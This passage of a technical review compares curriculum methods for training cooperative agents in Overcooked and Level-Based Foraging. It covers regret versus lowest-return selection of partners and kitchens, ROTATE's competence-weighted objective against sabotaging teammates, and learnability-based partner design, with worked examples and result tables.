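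You et al. compared their method with MAESTRO, domain randomisation and the robust variant of Prioritized Level Replay. The last two used self-play. They tested on five kitchens from an earlier study instead of the standard ones. That study had ranked kitchens by the highest score that self-play could reach and picked the best, the worst and three in between.

The first test partner was a human proxy, a program fitted to data from human players. With it, the new method had the highest average on all five kitchens, and the lead was statistically significant on all but the hardest. The new method also did best in cross-play. Choosing partners by lowest return worked better than choosing them at random. Prioritized Level Replay also improved when it used return instead of estimated regret, so changing the score helped even without a partner curriculum.

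Then 20 people from the local student community played with the agents. The new method again scored highest in the four easier kitchens, and participants ranked it highest for collaboration and preferred it overall. In the hardest kitchen, there was no significant difference between methods. You and your colleagues suspect that training on difficult pairs may have biased the agent towards certain ways of coordinating. Another possible reason is that this kitchen was classed as hardest because even the best self-play score there was low, so a good agent had little room to outscore a poor one.

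The agreement between the proxy and real people is encouraging, but each method had only three training runs, fewer than in the MAESTRO experiments.

### Does regret ignore coordination?

You et al. explain their result by arguing that regret measures how much is lost by not acting optimally and leaves out coordination, while return comes from rewards that the partners earn together.

This would be right for the single-player regret formula in their review of earlier work, but MAESTRO's regret also depends on the co-player. In a cooperative game, it is the shared return that the best response to this particular partner would achieve, minus the shared return that the student achieves now. Suppose the partner keeps bringing onions to the pot but never serves the soup. The best response would be to do nothing but serve, and the pair might earn 160. If the student also fetches onions, and serves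 only when it happens to be holding a dish, the pair might earn 20. The regret of 140 directly measures how poorly the student coordinates with this partner.

MAESTRO doesn't compare the pair with the best possible team, which would replace both cooks. If that team earned 200, the student's shortfall would be 180, of which 40 would be due to the partner. The objection has some force against that comparison, because the student can't do anything about the 40.

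The experiment does not test regret in this sense either. According to the settings listed in the first version of You and colleagues' paper, MAESTRO and the replay baseline used positive value loss, which measures only how much better an episode went than the student's value function predicted. It does not measure what a better student could have earned with the same partner. As with unsolved mazes, the score is about zero in a kitchen where the student never makes soup, even if a competent cook would earn 200. A kitchen where the student already serves many soups offers far more rewards to mispredict, so positive value loss may favour kitchens that the student handles fairly well.

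Consistent with this, MAESTRO's buffer filled with easy kitchens as training went on, while the new method's filled with very hard ones. You et al. take this as further evidence for using return. But they defined kitchens as easy if a trained agent and the human proxy earned a lot in them, and very hard if the pair earned little. A method that stores the kitchens with the lowest returns will therefore fill its buffer with "very hard" ones almost by definition. MAESTRO's drift towards easy kitchens is more informative, because its rule doesn't explicitly select for high returns.

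The results support using return rather than positive value loss in these kitchens. Return is also more practical, because the teacher can measure it directly from the episode without estimating what the best response would earn. Replay did poorly in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, which used maximum Monte Carlo, and this suggests that the other common estimate of regret has trouble with cooking as well. One could test whether regret itself is at fault by taking a few hundred pairs of kitchens and frozen partners, training a separate best response for each pair, and using those returns to calculate regret almost exactly. A student trained on the pairs with the highest regret could then be compared with one trained on the pairs with the lowest return.

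### Hopeless pairs and the solvability check

Three invented pairs show how the two rules differ when the teacher knows the true values:

| Pair | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing by lowest return selects the third pair, where nobody could earn anything. The adversary that minimised return in single-player mazes had the same fault. Choosing by highest regret selects the second pair, where the student serves four soups but could serve ten.

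You et al. defend choosing levels and partners with low returns as a way to raise the worst result with any partner. This is Wald's rule again. If one level-partner pair always earns 0, every policy has a worst result of 0, so the rule ranks a policy that cooks well no higher than one that never moves.

A solvability check removes many such pairs before they reach the teacher. Without one, You and colleagues' rule would fare badly on the random kitchens of Ruhdorfer and colleagues, where about one in four is unsolvable. After a partner had been paired with about 4,000 new kitchens, around 1,000 of them would have a return of zero whatever the student did, enough to fill the buffer. The student learns only from replayed kitchens, so with that partner it could end up training only on unsolvable ones. Kunal Jha and colleagues, in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*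 (2025), instead keep their kitchens solvable by placing the essential objects only where the cooks can reach them. Both methods take little computation on a small grid, but in a game with complicated physics, a designer may have no quick way to tell whether a level is possible.

Even a perfect check would leave the first pair in the list, and a teacher choosing by lowest return would then pick it over the second, although the student could gain at most 10 from it, compared with 120 from the second. The teacher would keep choosing slow kitchens, where long walks limit everyone to a soup or two, even after the student had mastered them. The two rules agree only if the best possible return is the same for every pair. Kitchens of 7 × 5 squares are all small, which may keep their best possible returns fairly close together and could partly explain why lowest return worked as well as it did. It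 would probably work less well in larger kitchens.

Some solvable kitchens are also currently too hard for the student. If the best possible return is 200 and the student earns 0, both rules select the pair, although the student may never make a first soup by chance and learn from it. You et al. acknowledge that selecting for low returns can lead to pairs like this, and they plan to try a score based on the chance of success.

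The check also examines only the kitchen, while a pair can be hopeless because of the partner. How often this happens depends on whether each cook must be able to reach every object or it is enough that one of them can, which the published description doesn't specify. Under the first rule, either cook can make soup alone unless the other blocks the way, so few pairs are hopeless, but the check also excludes kitchens like Forced Coordination, which need two cooks. Under the second rule, those kitchens stay in. The population includes early copies of the student that can barely cook, and a partner that never hands over an onion can hold the return at zero however well the student plays. Regret would also be zero for that pair, but ranking by lowest return would put it first. The problem gets worse when a program generates the partners and rewards them for lowering the return, because the easiest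 way to do that is never to cook.

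## Teammates generated to maximise regret, and how to keep them from sabotaging the task

Regret is zero for a partner with whom nobody could earn anything, so choosing partners by high regret should be safer than choosing them by low return. Hannah Erlebach and Jonathan Cook used regret to choose partners in a 2024 workshop paper on RACCOON (regret-based adaptive curricula for cooperation). Ruhdorfer and colleagues group RACCOON with the method of You and colleagues because both use a score to select training partners from a population. In 2025 slides, Wang, Rahman and colleagues credit Erlebach and Cook with the idea of "cooperative regret", meaning regret in a game where both players share the reward.

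If both the partner population and the kitchen are fixed, a teacher can train one best response per partner in advance and reuse its score. The teacher can also pick partners by other rules. Maximum Entropy Population training prioritises partners that are hard to work with, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, weight partners by either worst-case return or regret.

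All these rules can reveal only the weaknesses that some stored partner exposes. If every partner in the population walks clockwise, the teacher can't detect that the student is unable to work with one that walks anticlockwise. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains new teammates to expose the student's weaknesses. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and the proofs and results below come from its September 2026 revision. ROTATE has no level curriculum and trains a separate student for each layout.

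### Cooperative regret

Cooperative regret is B − C, where B is the best return that any partner could achieve with a given teammate and C is the return that the current student achieves with it. If the set of teammates is fixed, minimising the student's average regret is the same as maximising its average return, because the student cannot change B. The two objectives differ only when they are used to choose or train the teammates.

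The student can't always reduce its regret to zero. Wang and colleagues describe a one-step game in which two players simultaneously pick one of two objects and succeed only if they pick different ones. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and the student picks the first object with probability p. With a teammate that always picks the first object, a best response earns 1 and the student earns 1 − p on average, so the student's regret is p. With a teammate that always picks the second, the student's regret is 1 − p. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at p = 0.5, so no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5.

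In a longer game, the student could watch its teammate's first moves and adapt. ROTATE's student therefore chooses its actions based on the history of the game, while its teammates see only the current state.

ROTATE aims to train a student that minimises its largest regret over all competent teammates. A teammate is competent if it earns at least a threshold K when paired with its best response. This condition reflects an assumption that the student's future partners will at least be able to do the task.

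### Why a regret-maximising teammate may wreck the task

Without the condition, a teammate that maximises regret can be a very bad partner. In another game from the paper, the student picks A or B and the teammate picks X or Y. If the teammate picks X, the pair earns 5 whatever the student does. If it picks Y, the pair earns 1 with A and 0 with B. A student that picks A half the time has no regret with X and a regret of 0.5 with Y, where it earns 0.5 on average instead of 1. The regret-maximising teammate therefore picks Y, even though every possible student would earn more with X.

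A teammate can create much more regret if it behaves well with its best response and badly with the student. It might serve soup only with a partner that starts by stepping left, and block the corridor for everybody else. Researchers call this kind of signal a handshake. The best response's return, B, stays high and the student's return, C, drops to zero, so regret is about as large as it can be.

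Such a teammate is little use for training. Once it starts blocking the corridor, the reward is low whatever the student does, so the student learns nothing about which actions help. The student could still learn the secret signal, but a signal used by one hostile teammate is unlikely to help with others.

### A bound on competence from the start of the game

One remedy is to reward the teammate for what it achieves with its best response. The teammate then maximises

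(B − C) + λB,

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight on competence. Let M be the highest value of B that any teammate could reach, and m the lowest value of C that any teammate could force on the current student. Theorem 1 in the *ROTATE* paper guarantees that a teammate that maximises this objective has

B ≥ (λM + m) / (λ + 1).

A teammate with B = M would score at least λM, because regret is never negative. The maximising teammate scores at least as much, so (1 + λ)B − C ≥ λM. Since C is at least m, the bound follows.

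If the maximum M is 100 and the minimum m is 0, λ = 1 guarantees that some partner could earn at least 50 with the teammate. A guarantee of K requires λ to be at least (K − m)/(M − K), so a guarantee of 75 requires at least 75/25 = 3, and a guarantee of 90 requires at least 90/10 = 9.

A more competent teammate can be less challenging for the student. In the game with X and Y, any λ above 0.125 makes X the better choice against the student that picks A half the time. The pair then earns 5, compared with at most 1 with Y, but the student has nothing left to learn from X, while Y would have taught it to pick A.

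### Why the start of the game is not enough

The bound covers only games that the teammate plays with its best response from the usual starting position. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a kitchen with a corridor one square wide. The robot cooks well, but if its partner comes too close, it makes a safety stop and doesn't move for the rest of the game. Its best response keeps its distance, so the robot passes the competence test. If a student comes too close, the robot blocks the kitchen and nobody can make another soup.

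On one definition, an objective incentivises sabotage if a teammate can score higher by becoming incompetent in states it reaches with the student. A teammate is incompetent in a state if even the best possible partner, taking over from the student there, would do badly. A low return with the student is not enough to show sabotage. If another partner could do well from the same state, the teammate may be using a convention that the student doesn't know, which makes it a good teammate to train with.

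The definition applies to the objective because the same behaviour can have different causes. For example, a designer who cares about safety might also build a robot that stops. Niklas Lauffer and colleagues (2025) also attribute the problem to the objective, but their remedy is to require each teammate to be a best response to some partner. The robot chef might pass that test too, because if its partner never triggers a stop, it doesn't matter what the robot would do after one.

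Curricula over levels do not usually have this problem. A teacher may build a bad maze, but its walls don't move in response to the student once the game starts.

### A bound on competence throughout the game

ROTATE's final objective measures regret and competence from states in the middle of games as well. Some of these states come from games between the teammate and the student, and others from games between the teammate and its best response. The teammate maximises the sum of four averages:

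- regret, over states from games with the student;
- regret, over states from games with the best response;
- λ₁ × the best possible return, over states from games with the student;
- λ₂ × the best possible return, over states from games with the best response.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the robot chef can earn 100 with its best response but earns nothing with the current student, who always walks too close. Half of the states in their games come after the chef stops working. A second teammate never stops working but uses an unfamiliar convention. It can also earn 100 with its best response, and it earns 40 with the student. For simplicity, we ignore that less time remains later in the game.

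| | Robot that stops | Teammate with an unfamiliar convention |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from the start | 100 | 60 |
| Average regret, states from games with the student | 50 | 60 |
| Average regret, states from games with the best response | 100 | 60 |
| Best possible return, states from games with the student | 50 | 100 |
| Best possible return, states from games with the best response | 100 | 100 |

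When regret is measured only from the start, the robot scores 100 + 100λ and the cooperative teammate scores 60 + 100λ, so the robot wins for any λ. Under the new objective, the robot scores 150 + 50λ₁ + 100λ₂ and the cooperative teammate scores 120 + 100λ₁ + 100λ₂, so the cooperative teammate wins if λ₁ is above 0.6. In this example, measuring regret in more states does not remove the incentive to sabotage without a weight on competence. Only λ₁ affects which teammate wins, because the λ₂ term is the same for both.

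Theorem 2 gives the corresponding guarantee. Let Λ = λ₁ + λ₂, and let M and m now be the highest best-response return and the lowest student return that a teammate can produce on average over these states. A teammate that maximises the objective has an average best possible return of at least

(ΛM + 2m) / (Λ + 2).

The average gives states from games with the student a weight of (λ₁ + 1)/(Λ + 2) and gives the remaining weight to states from games with the best response. With a maximum of 100 and a minimum of 0, guaranteeing 50 requires Λ = 2, and guaranteeing 75 requires Λ = 6.

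Because the theorem bounds only an average, it allows some sabotage. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 3, both kinds of state have a weight of one half. If 100 is the highest possible return from any state, the teammate could average 100 in games with its best response and only 50 in games with the student, and still meet the guarantee of 75. Half of the states the student encounters could then be hopeless. With λ₁ = 6 and λ₂ = 0, the average in games with the student must be at least about 71.

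Wang and colleagues also point out that their theory does not explain why competent teammates should help the student learn. They have to show by experiment that such teammates help.

### The training loop

ROTATE alternates between creating a teammate and training the student:

1. Freeze the student. Start a new teammate and a new best response, both with random networks.
2. Let the teammate play full games with the student and with the best response, and save states from both.
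3. Start further games from the saved states with the partners swapped. The best response takes over in states from the student's games, and the student takes over in states from the best response's games.
4. Train the best response to earn as much as possible with the teammate. Train the teammate to earn more with the best response and less with the student, with extra weight on the former. Repeat from step 2 until the training budget for this teammate runs out.
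5. Add the teammate to a buffer that keeps every earlier one.
6. Train the student with teammates drawn from the buffer with equal probability, then return to step 1.

If a game can't restart from a saved state, the program can play until a random moment and then replace one partner with the other.

The swaps in step 3 make handshakes less useful because the teammate can't rely on the current position to identify its partner. Suppose the teammate cooperates only in positions it normally reaches with the best response. The student now starts some games in those positions, where the teammate has to lower the student's return to raise regret. The best response also starts some games in positions the student reached, where the teammate loses points for sabotage.

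Unlike the uniform draw in step 6, MAESTRO's rule gives most games to the opponent with the highest regret. Wang and colleagues avoid such a rule because regret with some teammates may be irreducible, as in the two-object game, which could stall training. ROTATE still targets the student's current weaknesses when it trains each new teammate.

A drawback is that the method needs a lot of computation, because every round trains two new networks from scratch. The best response is also only an approximation. To check how close it was, the researchers trained new best responses to five teammates on Counter Circuit, with twice as much training. These scored only 0.9 points more than the originals on average, but the differences for individual teammates ranged from 29 points less to 23 points more. The highest estimated regret in each round on this layout was about 25 to 50, so the error for a single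 teammate can be nearly as large as the regret.

### The sabotage game

To test the objective, Wang and colleagues designed a five-step game in which both players see everything that has happened so far. At each step, each player chooses H, T or S, where S stands for sabotage. The pair earns 1 if both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if one chooses H and the other T. If either chooses S, the pair loses 1 and the game ends.

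Suppose the student always plays T. A teammate that always plays H could earn 5 with its best response and earns 0 with the student, so the regret is 5. If the teammate switches to S as soon as it sees a T, it earns 0 in the first step and −1 in the second, which raises the regret to 6. It can still earn 5 with a partner that always plays H. Both teammates therefore have the same competence from the start, so no value of λ in the simpler objective would discourage the switch.

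The game has 341 possible histories after which play continues, few enough to check the teammate's policy in every one. Teammates that maximised regret only from the start of the game chose S almost every time in more than a third of these histories. ROTATE teammates almost never chose S.

A second experiment varied the weights on competence. As in the robot example, competence in the student's own games mattered most. The average probability of sabotage was zero with λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 0, compared with 0.08 with λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 5. The simpler objective also reduced sabotage, but the probability was still 0.21 with λ = 5.

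### Results with unseen teammates

The main experiments used the five standard Overcooked layouts and Level-Based Foraging, where two players collect apples scattered over a grid. Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six methods, all with the same number of training steps:

- Fictitious Co-Play.
- BRDiv, which builds teams whose members work well with each other but badly with members of other teams.
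- CoMeDi, which trains each new teammate to work badly with an earlier one, but also rewards it for cooperating from some states in the middle of a game.
- COLE, the method of Li and colleagues, which keeps adding agents trained to work with the members of a population that are hardest to cooperate with.
- PAIRED, adapted to train a teammate instead of a level builder, with regret measured only from the start.
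- Minimax Return, which uses ROTATE's loop but trains each teammate to make the student's return as low as possible.

The evaluation used 9 to 13 competent test teammates for each task. Some came from ordinary joint training with different random seeds and rewards, some came from BRDiv, and some were hand-written programs. Each method had six training runs. To make scores comparable across teammates of different ability, each return was divided by an estimate of the best possible return with that teammate, so a score of 1 matches the best response.

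ROTATE had the highest average normalised return on five of the six tasks, and the same method ranks first on each task when raw returns are used. The next table shows the raw averages for ROTATE, CoMeDi (the strongest other method overall) and Minimax Return, with 95% intervals in brackets. Foraging scores are percentages of apples collected, and one soup in Overcooked is worth 20 points.

| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Minimax Return |
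|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 [88.9, 90.1] | 85.8 [85.1, 86.6] | 19.0 [18.4, 19.7] |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 [173.6, 176.7] | 145.2 [143.1, 147.4] | 107.9 [106.7, 109.1] |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 [248.2, 255.1] | 168.3 [164.9, 171.7] | 258.6 [256.6, 260.5] |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 [82.2, 84.1] | 71.7 [70.5, 72.8] | 64.6 [63.6, 65.6] |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 [114.2, 116.8] | 111.6 [110.1, 113.1] | 77.9 [76.6, 79.2] |
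| Forced Coordination | 107.0 [105.5, 108.5] | 103.5 [101.8, 105.2] | 36.3 [35.5, 37.0] |

ROTATE leads CoMeDi by about one and a half soups per game in Cramped Room, but by less than a quarter of a soup in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. The narrow intervals reflect only the variation between training runs with these particular teammates, and another set of 9 to 13 teammates could easily shift the averages by more. CoMeDi's scores in Coordination Ring, for example, depended on unusually good results with the teammates from ordinary joint training.

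For an agent that must work with anybody, its worst result is at least as interesting as its average. These are the lowest normalised returns with any test teammate:

| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.79 [0.71, 0.87] | 0.78 [0.73, 0.83] | 0.15 [0.11, 0.20] |
| Cramped Room | 0.34 [0.32, 0.36] | 0.27 [0.22, 0.35] | 0.28 [0.25, 0.30] |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.56 [0.51, 0.63] | 0.37 [0.35, 0.39] | 0.64 [0.57, 0.70] |
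| Counter Circuit | 0.39 [0.36, 0.43] | 0.24 [0.18, 0.32] | 0.31 [0.27, 0.35] |
| Coordination Ring | 0.42 [0.39, 0.45] | 0.28 [0.25, 0.33] | 0.26 [0.22, 0.30] |
| Forced Coordination | 0.47 [0.44, 0.51] | 0.42 [0.40, 0.44] | 0.16 [0.14, 0.19] |

ROTATE's advantage in Coordination Ring is much clearer here than in the averages. Still, on four of the five Overcooked layouts, it earned less than half of what was possible when paired with at least one teammate.

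Asymmetric Advantages is the exception in both tables. Each cook has everything it needs in its own half of the kitchen, and the two share only the pots on the counter between them. A hostile teammate can't do much damage there, and the student learns to cook alone, which already earns a high return. ROTATE's estimated regret on this layout stayed below zero after the eighth round, although true regret can't be negative. The new teammates and their best responses, trained from scratch each round, earned less together than the teammates earned with the student. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a robust student and partly to too little training in each round.

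In Forced Coordination, by contrast, a teammate can minimise return just by not handing items over. Minimax Return scored lowest of the seven methods on this layout and in Level-Based Foraging.

The team also tested the students with human proxies on the five Overcooked layouts, scoring them relative to what two copies of the proxy earned together. ROTATE had the highest average in Coordination Ring (0.68, interval 0.66 to 0.73) and Forced Coordination (0.61, interval 0.58 to 0.65), but both intervals overlap CoMeDi's. Other methods scored slightly higher on the remaining three layouts. ROTATE was more consistent, with no score below 0.61, while CoMeDi scored 0.43 in Asymmetric Advantages and Minimax Return scored 0.25 in Forced Coordination.

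This is encouraging, but it isn't a test with people. The human evidence for COLE is stronger, since Li and colleagues had 130 participants play with their agents, and the participants preferred COLE to earlier methods.

### Which parts of ROTATE helped?

As Wang and colleagues raised λ₁ and λ₂ to make the training teammates more cooperative, the student generally earned more with them. With the test teammates, high weights worked best in Level-Based Foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, but intermediate weights worked best on the other three layouts. A teammate trained mostly to earn a high return with its best response has less incentive to find the student's weaknesses, as in the game with X and Y. The theorems do not determine the best weights, so a designer has to tune them for each task.

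The benchmark results support the per-state objective less clearly than the sabotage game does. Maximising regret only from the start of the game did worse than ROTATE on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, but adding the simple competence bound narrowed the gap on four of the six tasks. In these kitchens, much of the benefit may come from rewarding competence at all, and less from measuring it in the middle of games.

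Without the buffer, the student did worse on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, probably because it forgot how to work with earlier teammates. The order of training also seems to help. A new student trained on ROTATE's complete set of teammates from the beginning did worse than the original student on three layouts and about as well on the other three tasks.

When the researchers sorted the Counter Circuit teammates by behaviour, they found seven conventions, including passing onions over the counter, receiving them, and doing everything alone. No teammate blocked its partner or hoarded ingredients. In Level-Based Foraging, 2 of the 30 teammates did nothing, so the competence reward does not prevent every training failure.

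They also looked for handshakes by replacing some of the best response's actions with random ones. A teammate that waits for a secret signal should suddenly stop cooperating once the signal becomes unreliable. On Counter Circuit, the average return fell gradually, from 141 with no random actions to 136 with 20%, 102 with 50% and 16 with 100%. An average over all the teammates could hide one or two handshakes, but they can't have been common.

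### Why low return helped in one study and hurt in another

You et al. got good results by choosing the partners and kitchens with the lowest returns, whereas teammates trained to lower the return produced some of the worst students in the *ROTATE* experiments. The difference most likely comes from where the partners came from. You et al. used frozen copies of the student, which had learned to earn the same reward they now shared with the student and had no incentive to lower it. If a pair did badly, it might have been because the copy was unskilled, the kitchen was awkward, or the two cooks got in each other's way. The student can often learn something from an awkward kitchen or from cooks getting in each other's way.

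Choosing the worst partner from a short list is also much less extreme than training an adversary. Suppose a population contains five past copies that earn between 60 and 140 with the student. The lowest-return rule picks the copy that earns 60. A trained adversary isn't limited to the list, so if it can reduce the return to 0 by refusing to hand over onions, training will push it to do so.

The kitchen layouts may also have helped limit sabotage. You et al. removed kitchens with unreachable objects before training. If their check required each cook to be able to reach everything, a cook could work alone in most of the remaining kitchens, as in Asymmetric Advantages, where even hostile teammates did no harm.

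You et al. compared low return with a score based on the student's prediction errors, while Wang et al. compared it with regret against a trained best response. Neither study compared selection by low return with selection by regret on the same set of partners. ROTATE's buffer would make that comparison easier, because every teammate in it already has an approximate best response.

Restricting what an adversary can produce is a middle course between selecting partners and training them freely. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) use an adversary that maximises regret by searching inside a frozen generative model of cooperative partners. It can find partners that the student handles badly, but it can't change the model to create a saboteur. The student's remaining weaknesses depend on how fully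 the model covers the range of real partners.

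## August 2025: scoring level and partner pairs by how much can be learned

ROTATE measures regret slowly because it trains a best response for every partner, and MAESTRO's quick estimates are unreliable. In August 2025, Ruhdorfer and colleagues introduced Unsupervised Partner Design, which drops regret and scores a partner by how much the student's return varies from one game to the next. A joint version scores a kitchen and a partner together. The idea came from research on single-player levels, which had found that the usual estimates of regret poorly predicted what a student could learn.

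### The complaint about regret estimates

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss in a game where a simulated robot uses laser distance readings to find its way to a goal. They took a student trained with Prioritized Level Replay and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly from those it almost never solved to those it almost always solved. They then compared each level's scores with its learnability, defined as

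p(1 − p),

where p is the student's success rate on the level. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with the success rate itself. Positive value loss was weakly correlated with learnability, but so noisy that many mastered levels scored high too.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees so little of its surroundings can't predict its return accurately. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the value function predicts 0.5 on every level. Maximum Monte Carlo then gives 0.5 to every level the student has ever solved and −0.5 to the rest, so a mastered level scores as high as one the student solves half the time. With accurate predictions, any level solved at least once would score 1 − p, where p is the student's success rate on that level. This equals the true regret if a perfect player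 always succeeds.

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is highest when p is one half. Vinyals and colleagues had used the same product to favour evenly matched opponents. One justification is that p is the chance of a successful game to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues (2023) also proved, for two simple kinds of learner, that training on the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at the next step.

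The resulting method, Sampling For Learnability, typically plays 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores in a buffer, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. After 50 updates it builds a new buffer. To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each trained agent on 10,000 solvable random levels, then reran it on the ones where it did worst to remove the effect of bad luck. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success over the whole set, but Sampling For Learnability did better on its worst levels than domain randomisation, Prioritized Level Replay or ACCEL did on theirs.

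A teacher that used almost exact regret did about as well. Rutherford and colleagues gave it only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p. When they included unsolvable levels, the same score did badly, because 1 − p is highest on levels that nobody can finish. Their results therefore count against the estimates of regret rather than regret itself.

### A better estimate of regret

In January 2026, Mead and colleagues replied with a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, which measures how far the student's predicted return falls after it reaches a good position. Suppose the predicted return rises to 0.9 as the student nears the goal, then falls to 0.2 after a wrong turn. If the game has no randomness and the predictions are right, another policy could repeat the moves up to the good position and earn about 0.9 from there. The drop of 0.7 counts towards the level's score. The full formula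 averages such losses over shorter and longer stretches of play and over all steps of the episode.

They tested the new estimate in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the student can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only way to the goal. Prioritized Level Replay did much better on locked test mazes with the new estimate than with either of the old ones. Sampling For Learnability did poorly. It uses only the final outcome of each episode, so it gives the same score to a locked maze and an ordinary one that the student solves equally often, although the student can learn more from the locked one.

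The new estimate still can't distinguish impossible levels from unsolved ones. An overoptimistic value function could give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score of any level the student has never solved to zero. They tested the estimate only in single-player mazes, and it may be harder to use with partners. If a clumsy partner happens to put an onion in the pot, the predicted return goes up, but the student may have no way to make that happen again.

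### Partners made from the student

Unsupervised Partner Design builds on E3T, a method that Yan and colleagues published in 2023. E3T needs no stored population. Its partner is a mixture of the student's current policy and a policy that moves at random:

partner = ε × random policy + (1 − ε) × student.

At ε = 0 the partner is a copy of the student, and at ε = 1 it acts entirely at random. Yan and colleagues set ε by hand for each layout and type of partner. Ruhdorfer and colleagues let it vary and add a selection step:

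1. Draw ε at random between 0 and 1.
2. With some probability, give the random policy lasting preferences, such as often moving left or often standing still. Otherwise it picks all six actions equally often.
3. Mix the random policy with the student.
4. Play ten games with the student and this partner, and use the variance of the ten returns as the partner's score.
5. Repeat for 8,192 partners and keep the K with the highest scores, where K is 512.
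6. Train the student with partners from this buffer, and rebuild the buffer after every four rounds of training.

If every game ends in either 0 or a fixed return R, the variance is R² × p(1 − p), so the score is learnability multiplied by a constant. Variance also works when a game can end with any number of soups. But it includes differences in return due to luck, and a partner that moves partly at random adds many of these however well the student plays.

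The method favoured partners closer to the student in Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, and more random partners in the two easier layouts. It also tended to select partners biased towards one direction early in training and towards the opposite direction later. Ruhdorfer and colleagues compare this to breaking conventions. The comparison is a little generous, because a partner that often moves left isn't following a plan to go round the kitchen the other way, and when it does act sensibly, it does what the student would do.

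Partners that make random moves may still be useful because they create many unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues found that such situations cause most of the trouble with new partners in Overcooked.

### How much does the score add?

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained six agents per method on each of the five standard layouts and paired them with four to nine test partners per layout, including agents that move at random or stand still. The table gives average returns. "No score" means training with randomly generated partners, without the selection step, and "no bias" means that the random part of a partner has no preferred actions.

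| Layout | MEP | E3T | No bias | No score | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 100.5 | 101.3 | 102.1 | 106.9 | 108.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136.2 | 127.9 | 159.9 | 164.0 | 181.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 40.3 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 12.7 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 48.8 | 41.3 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 48.7 |
| Average | 67.8 | 76.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

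(MEP is Maximum Entropy Population training, here with a population of 48.)

Random partner generation accounts for most of the improvement. Without scoring, it beats E3T by 13.2 points, and scoring adds another 4.4. Almost four fifths of that added gain comes from Asymmetric Advantages, where results varied a lot (the standard deviation was 28.4 without scoring and 15.1 with it). On the other four layouts, scoring adds an average of 1.1 points, about a twentieth of what one soup is worth.

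If these standard deviations describe the spread across the six training runs, the average difference of 4.4 has a standard error of about 3, so chance could produce a gap that large fairly often. The score may well help a little, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

The scoring step also requires many games. Ten games with each of 8,192 partners is 81,920 games, while four rounds of training with 512 parallel games is 2,048. The method therefore seems to play about 40 games to choose partners for every game it uses for training. Training still takes only minutes because Overcooked runs so fast on a graphics processor, but in a slower simulator, random generation alone might be better.

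The lead over MEP may also come from a small network that predicts the partner's next action from its last five moves. E3T and Unsupervised Partner Design both include this network, but the MEP agents lacked it. In Forced Coordination, Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran E3T with ε = 0, which makes it self-play plus this network. It scored 41.3, against 33.4 for ordinary self-play.

Replacing variance with other measures of learnability made little difference, as long as the measure didn't simply select copies of the student. This again suggests that the supply of partners matters more than the exact score.

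Ruhdorfer and colleagues published a later version at ICML in 2026. It adds Level-Based Foraging, the apple-collecting game from the ROTATE experiments. In the abstract, they claim strong performance in all three test games compared with methods that do and don't use populations. The scores here come from the 2025 version, but the code released with the later one gives almost the same average for Coordination Ring, 69.3.

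### The user study

Twelve people played with agents trained by self-play, MEP, E3T and Unsupervised Partner Design, without knowing which was which. They played 144 games in all, 36 with each method, on three layouts. One of the three layouts differs between the paper's main text and its appendix. Agents trained by Unsupervised Partner Design earned significantly higher returns than those trained by each of the other methods. Participants also preferred them overall and found them more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating.

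The study had only twelve participants, all between 26 and 34 years old. It also left out the version without the score, so it supports the method as a whole but can't show whether selecting partners by variance made any difference to people. MEP and E3T ranked differently with people than with artificial partners, so such studies are worth running even when they have to be small.

### Scoring the kitchen and the partner together

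The joint version draws a random kitchen and a random partner, plays several games with the pair and stores both under a single score. It therefore compares whole pairs, as MAESTRO does, but discards old scores each time it rebuilds the buffer. Kitchens differ in how many soups a good team can make, so plain variance would favour kitchens with high returns. To correct for this, Ruhdorfer and colleagues divide by the square of the average return:

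score = variance of the returns / (average return)².

They tested the method on a version of the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge with kitchens of 5 × 5 squares, where the generator can produce unsolvable kitchens. Each method trained for a billion steps. The agents then met new partners in three layouts they had not trained on:

| Training | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Average |
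|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random kitchens, self-play | 41.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 | 24.8 |
| Kitchens chosen by learnability, E3T partners with ε = 0.5 | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 43.4 |
| Random kitchens, random partners | 86.4 | 53.6 | 9.7 | 49.9 |
| Kitchen and partner scored together | 97.0 | 60.0 | 17.1 | 58.0 |

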